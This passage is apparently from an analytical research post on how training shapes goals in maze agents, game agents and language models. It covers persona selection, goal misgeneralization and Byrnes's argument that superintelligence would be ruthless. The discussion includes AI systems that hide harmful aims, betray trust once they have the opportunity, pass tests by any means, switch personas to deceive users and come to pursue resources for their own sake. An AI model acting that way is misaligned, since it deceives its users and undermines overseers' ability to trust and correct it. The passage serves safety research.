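The published behavior doesn't show whether the agent has a learned motivation, because a fixed tendency to move right and jump would produce most of it. Researchers could test this with levels where the agent must first take a long detour to the left to get further right. An agent that searched for routes to the right might take the detour, while one with a fixed tendency would keep pushing against the obstacle. The Sokoban agents are better candidates for learned motivation, since they form plans and usually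 correct bad plans that researchers impose on them.

In the insecure-code case, a learned optimizer with a harmful objective should show a consistent aim, unless it was hiding that aim. The fine-tuned models gave many kinds of harmful answers, and only to some questions. Learned optimization is compatible with this pattern but gives no reason to expect it, or to expect such a different result when users in the training data ask for the insecure code.

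Personas and learned optimization could also occur together. Marks and colleagues describe a "router" that chooses which persona a language model enacts. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal. This is closer to the learned optimization that Hubinger and colleagues described, because the goal would belong to the mechanism that selects the personas. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be fairly simple, with a goal that developers could predict from the training and that might not carry over to very different situations.

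### Whether the general scheme could be wrong

Critics could object that "a prior plus selection" fits any result, because a learned proxy can be attributed to the prior and a learned intended goal to a strong enough reward. The worked example is open to this objection. With an advantage of 0.03, the proxy ends at 31 percent, but it would end at 83 percent with starting odds of 99 to 1, or at 87 percent with the original odds and a *β* of 0.1. Someone free to choose the odds and *β* after seeing the result could match almost any single observation.

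Several observations together are harder to match. In the scheme, the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the intended goal's advantage grows:

log(odds) = log(starting odds) − Δ/*β*.

Researchers could train many agents with different random seeds, vary the share of levels that separate the goals, and count how many agents learn the proxy. If 90 percent learned it when the other goal had no advantage, and 55 percent did when that advantage was 0.02, those results would determine both the starting odds and *β*. The scheme would then predict 31 percent at 0.03, and a result of 50 or 5 percent would count against it. Training for longer on levels where the goals tie would test whether the odds stay constant or shift toward the simpler goal, as Elliott and colleagues' learner implies.

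The scheme also becomes testable when a theory specifies the prior before anyone sees the result. Brown and Young measured saliences in agents with one stage of training and used them to predict fairly well the preferences of agents with two stages. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line to generalize correctly, but those agents split about evenly. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, post-training refines a language model roughly within the range of existing personas. A motive unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against this. Cases where knowledge of people leads to the wrong prediction also count against it, such as the broad misalignment that followed training on a taste for bad recorder music.

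These more specific theories don't apply equally well to both kinds of system, because human character doesn't help predict the behavior of an agent that has never observed anyone. Shared features help explain which objects a maze agent approaches, and the similarity between a new prompt and the training examples helps predict how harmful a fine-tuned language model's answer will be. A theory of which features a network has learned, and how strongly training attaches value to each, could therefore cover both kinds of system. In language models, some of those features would represent kinds of people, and predicting their effects would still require knowing what such people tend to do.

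## What agents trained from scratch can show about language models

Maze and game agents show that reward can give a network a goal without any persona. Researchers disagree about what this implies for a language model, which already has personas when reinforcement learning begins. Marks and colleagues expect post-training to mostly reuse those personas. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future "brain-like" AI, expects that AI far more capable than humans will gain its abilities by pursuing outcomes. He also expects it to lack the restraint that today's models copy from human text.

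### Why post-training might reuse personas

Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior from scratch, as they believe it did in AlphaZero. They still expect personas to account for much of this behavior in language models, partly because post-training may teach little new. For example, a model pretrained on both good and bad code can write either, but it often writes bad code because that is the more likely continuation. Training it to write good code then mostly gets it to use an ability it already had. The more of the finished network comes from pretraining, the more of its agency probably does too.

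Marks and colleagues also argue that personas are an easy way for a network to do what post-training rewards. A network that has learned to model people with many kinds of aims can reuse this ability by modeling a character with particular goals and beliefs. Almost all post-training consists of conversations in which the assistant earns reward for acting as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Developers don't train assistants to write strange strings that decode into the motions of robotic arms. Marks and colleagues also think that deep learning tends to adapt the mechanisms a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones to different uses across vertebrates.

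The maze agents give this last claim some support. Brown and Young predicted the agents' preferences fairly well by treating training as the smallest change that gives a new goal its target value. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues proposes a similar rule for language models, in which fine-tuning does the least learning that fits the data and favors characters that are simple or common, and close to what the network already does.

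The commenter imagines training a network on documents about an AI assistant called John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach. Rewarding the network for liking the beach should make it more likely to express John's other tastes. If the network has also read about Sam, who likes the beach and basketball, the reward for liking the beach fits both characters equally well. If there were four times as many documents about John, and this set the starting odds, John should remain favored by four to one, just as two goals that earn equal reward keep their starting odds. Researchers could test this by varying the number of documents or the order in which the network reads them.

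Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the sentence as part of a programming file and continued the file. They count such behavior against the strongest shoggoth views, because outside conversations the model shows no more sign of its own aims than a pretrained model does. But a network with a goal might not show it in such an unfamiliar setting. Post-training also has some effect outside conversations. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject, although the text contained no assistant for it to play.

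### New skills and new motives

Marks and colleagues cite two studies that give mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches new skills. Language models struggled to learn the ciphers in Guo and colleagues (2025), while small models appeared to acquire new abilities from chess puzzles in Donoway and colleagues (2025).

Both results concern skills, so they are only indirect evidence about motives. A person can learn a cipher without changing character, and a persona could presumably do the same. A network could also acquire a new motive without new skills. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that always runs to the right needs almost the same skills as one that goes for the coin. The chess result suggests that post-training can build something new, but not that it would build a goal.

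Marks and colleagues expect the argument from existing abilities to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives a network more opportunity to develop agency outside its personas. Anthropic raises the same worry in its summary for general readers. The argument that personas are an easy solution could also weaken if developers trained models for work unlike anything in human experience, such as directly operating equipment in hundreds of factories. But later models are also trained on text about earlier AI assistants, which may give them a more detailed character to draw on. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no sense that personas had become a worse guide to behavior, though they were reporting an impression rather than a measurement.

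### Byrnes's argument from competence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He first argues that an AI could not found and run innovative companies for years by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.

Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them. Imitation brings human restraint along with human competence, because the people in the data are mostly not ruthless, but consequentialism doesn't. A consequentialist AI that aims to make a person happy could do so by drugging them by force. A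 penalty for lying may teach it only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot take an AI far beyond its human data. Humanity invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy, which he attributes to consequentialism in human brains. He concludes that developers who want AI that can do the same must either give language models the full power of consequentialism or replace them with systems that have it. He expects developers to replace them, but thinks either route would produce ruthless AI by default.

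Byrnes defends this step by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For them to make scientific progress, something must select which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection has to depend on consequences, because errors would otherwise accumulate. Over the centuries, the results of selection would replace what the models had learned in pretraining.

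A commenter objected that people are consequentialists too, and that their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A good enough imitator might copy both the way people invent things and the instincts that restrain them. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself in a way that would carry over to an unfamiliar subject. Better models could disprove this claim about what imitation can achieve.

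In *Foom & Doom 2*, an earlier post, Byrnes writes that a consequentialist superintelligence could also have preferences that are not about outcomes, like a person's sincere wish to be a good friend, so he does not claim that consequentialism rules out restraint. He is pessimistic because nobody knows how to write a reward function that would produce such preferences.

### How little training a motive might need

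*Foom & Doom 2* attributes about 99 percent of current language models' competence to imitation. Byrnes illustrates this with somewhat made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof.

| Stage of training | Probability of a correct proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After training on human or AI preferences | 1% | 10 times |
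| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 30 times |

Pretraining supplies 47 of the about 49.5 powers of ten by which training improves the odds of finding a proof, or 95 percent. Post-training supplies the remaining factor of 300. But changing a motive may take a far smaller improvement than finding a proof. If a harmful motive started at odds of 1 to 100, multiplying those odds by 300 would make them 3 to 1. A model could therefore get nearly all its competence from imitation and still get its main motive from reward. This weakens the argument that personas will dominate because post-training teaches little.

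Byrnes describes a similar shift. He divides a pretrained model's behavior into lasting niceness, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as grumpy or incoherent answers. Preference training rewards both kinds of niceness equally because they look the same, so their ratio stays the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, which he thinks increases the share of treacherous behavior. He bases this partly on his general argument and partly on users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more. He doesn't know whether better training could avoid the effect entirely.

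### Byrnes's argument and the small agents

The CoinRun agent does not clearly fit either of Byrnes's explanations of competence. It did not learn by imitation, but a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would account for most of its behavior. The search for successful behavior took place during training, and the network may have kept only the resulting habits. Byrnes could reply that no set of habits would let an AI found a company. The Sokoban agents support him to the extent that they learned to plan from reward alone.

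The CoinRun agent did not ruthlessly pursue reward either, since it ran past the coin, the only object that earned any. But an agent can pursue a proxy just as ruthlessly, and Byrnes generally expects goal misgeneralization to make things worse. *Foom & Doom 2* explains how goal misgeneralization could happen in an AI that plans. Such an AI judges its plans by a learned forecast of their value, because the actual reward comes only after it acts. The forecast approximates the reward in familiar situations but can be wrong about a new kind of plan. CoinRun is a poor test of this account because the agent's actor does not use the critic's forecast during play.

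Byrnes expects future AI to keep learning as it acts, so that reward corrects its forecast about a plan once it has tried the plan. He thinks goal misgeneralization matters in such an AI only when an action is irreversible, so the correction comes too late, or when the AI deliberately avoids an experience that would change its values, as a person might refuse an addictive drug.

The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues studied made an irreversible mistake when it cleared a board on which trees could not grow back. Its slow recovery on other boards shows that a single correction may not be enough even for a reversible mistake. Brown and Young's maze agents show that further training can leave old values in place. An AI that never stopped learning could likewise keep a wrong value if nothing in its work tested it.

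### Whether AlphaZero pursues reward

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, argues that reward shapes an agent's behavior but does not necessarily become what the agent pursues. A critic offered AlphaZero as a counterexample because it plans by searching through possible games. Turner replied that combining a learned forecast with search does not make the whole system pursue reward, and that it might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree that AlphaZero optimized reward if most of its power came from searching directly on the reward signal.

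The critic answered that a deep enough search reaches finished games, where the true result replaces the network's forecast and removes any errors. On this view, the network only stores answers that a longer search would have found. The critic also noted that chess and Go programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, if that makes victory more certain. They do this because the reward depends on winning, regardless of the margin.

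Suppose AlphaZero's network predicts a value of 0.7 for capturing a queen and 0.5 for a quiet move that forces checkmate. If the search reaches the checkmate, the quiet move's value becomes 1 and the program plays it, but if the search stops too early, the program captures the queen. How closely the system pursues reward therefore depends on how much its search can correct the network. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela's network made cautious moves without search, while search strongly favored the winning moves.

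An experiment could show which goal is located in the search and which is in the network. After training, engineers could change the search to count a lost game as +1 and a won game as −1, without changing the network. The program should then play to lose when its search can reach the end of the game. Earlier in the game, it should still head for positions that the network associates with winning, because most of its searches would stop before the new scores applied. The search would be optimizing for the new reward, while the network's evaluations would still be based on the old one.

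AlphaZero can find the true result of a line of play because it has the exact rules of the game. A language model planning a research project has no such rules for the world and normally cannot check in advance how a plan will turn out. It must rely on learned judgments, so Turner's description probably fits the language model better than AlphaZero. Those judgments could come from a persona's values or from proxies that post-training rewarded.

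### Extending the persona or overriding it

In forum discussions of personas, one commenter expects reinforcement learning to build on them. This commenter reasons that predicting people requires predicting how they pursue goals, so most of a pretrained model's agency should already belong to its personas. Another expects personas to have no influence on a model capable of taking over the world. This second commenter argues that training already moves models away from pretraining, because the quality of an answer used to depend much more on the exact wording of the question. But people can also understand badly worded questions, so the change is equally consistent with a stronger persona.

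Adele Lopez thinks post-training does something "much weirder" than select a persona. She suspects that chance and the path of training may explain much of the difference in character between models. She raises the option of training many small models until one has a good character, then scaling that one up. Chance also affected the maze agents, whose preferences could change with the random seed alone.

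Reinforcement learning might also change a persona's character while keeping its machinery. A commenter on the persona selection model illustrates this possibility with *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which a model first learns to be helpful, harmless and honest. Training on difficult tasks then changes the model's idea of honesty, so that it no longer treats a convenient turn of phrase as a lie. At first the model gathers information and resources to be a better assistant. Working through that reason takes computation, so training gradually removes this step, and the model comes to pursue information and resources for their own sake.

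Another participant asked whether the result would share an origin with the Assistant but resemble no persona from pretraining, much as mammals' forelimbs share an origin but differ in form. The commenter agreed. If that is right, reuse does not guarantee a human character. Even if Marks and colleagues are correct that post-training adapts personas, the result could still lack the restraint that Byrnes attributes to imitation.

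It may also become harder to say whether such a goal belongs to the persona or to the network. In the comments on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, one person says that under the persona theory a language model has no values of its own and only simulates characters that do. Another replies that the distinction between the model and its characters matters less as the model's personality becomes more unified.

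The distinction still matters if a network learns to switch between personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who does not know. If it switched, the system would deceive users even though neither character lied. A commenter suspects that careless reinforcement learning could unintentionally produce such switching. Another suggests testing whether a probe trained to detect lies by the Assistant would also detect the switch.

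In these disputes, agents that copied human play before learning from reward are a closer comparison to language models than maze agents are. Self-play made a Diplomacy agent play less like the humans it had first copied, and reward training could make the Minecraft agent lose skills it had learned from people. Learning from people first therefore does not ensure that a network will keep acting like them, although neither experiment measured character or values.

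### What carries over from small agents

Proxies can arise in a language model for the same reason as in a maze agent. For example, if developers reward code that passes a set of tests, the model could learn to write working code or to pass tests by any means. When the tests are good, both goals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either one. The model's persona may make the first goal more likely, since a conscientious programmer would want the code to work.

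Salience probably affects language models in the same way, although researchers have measured its effect only in simple tasks. In Brown and Young's simplest formula, each feature of a rewarded goal gains value in proportion to its salience squared. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model's idea of a helpful person has salience 3 and its idea of what a grader will accept has salience 1. If reward supported both equally, the idea of a helpful person would receive nine tenths of the new value. If further training raised the salience of the other idea to 3, each would receive half of any value learned after that. Post-training could therefore favor personas at first and proxies later.

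The order of training stages should also matter, because what a network has already learned affects what reward adds. In the maze agents, however, order affected preferences much less than the goals did. Language models have longer and more varied training, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

The particular goals these agents learned do not carry over to language models, because they depended on details such as where the cheese was and how the network received colors. Predicting a language model's proxies requires knowing what its own training rewarded and which concepts it had available.

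These agents also don't show how human a language model's goals will look. A language model could learn a proxy from reward and still pursue it in a humanlike way, with excuses and expressions of regret copied from people. The maze agents showed no restraint toward people, but their mazes contained no people and their training gave them no human behavior to copy. We therefore can't infer from their behavior whether a language model would keep the restraint it learned from text.
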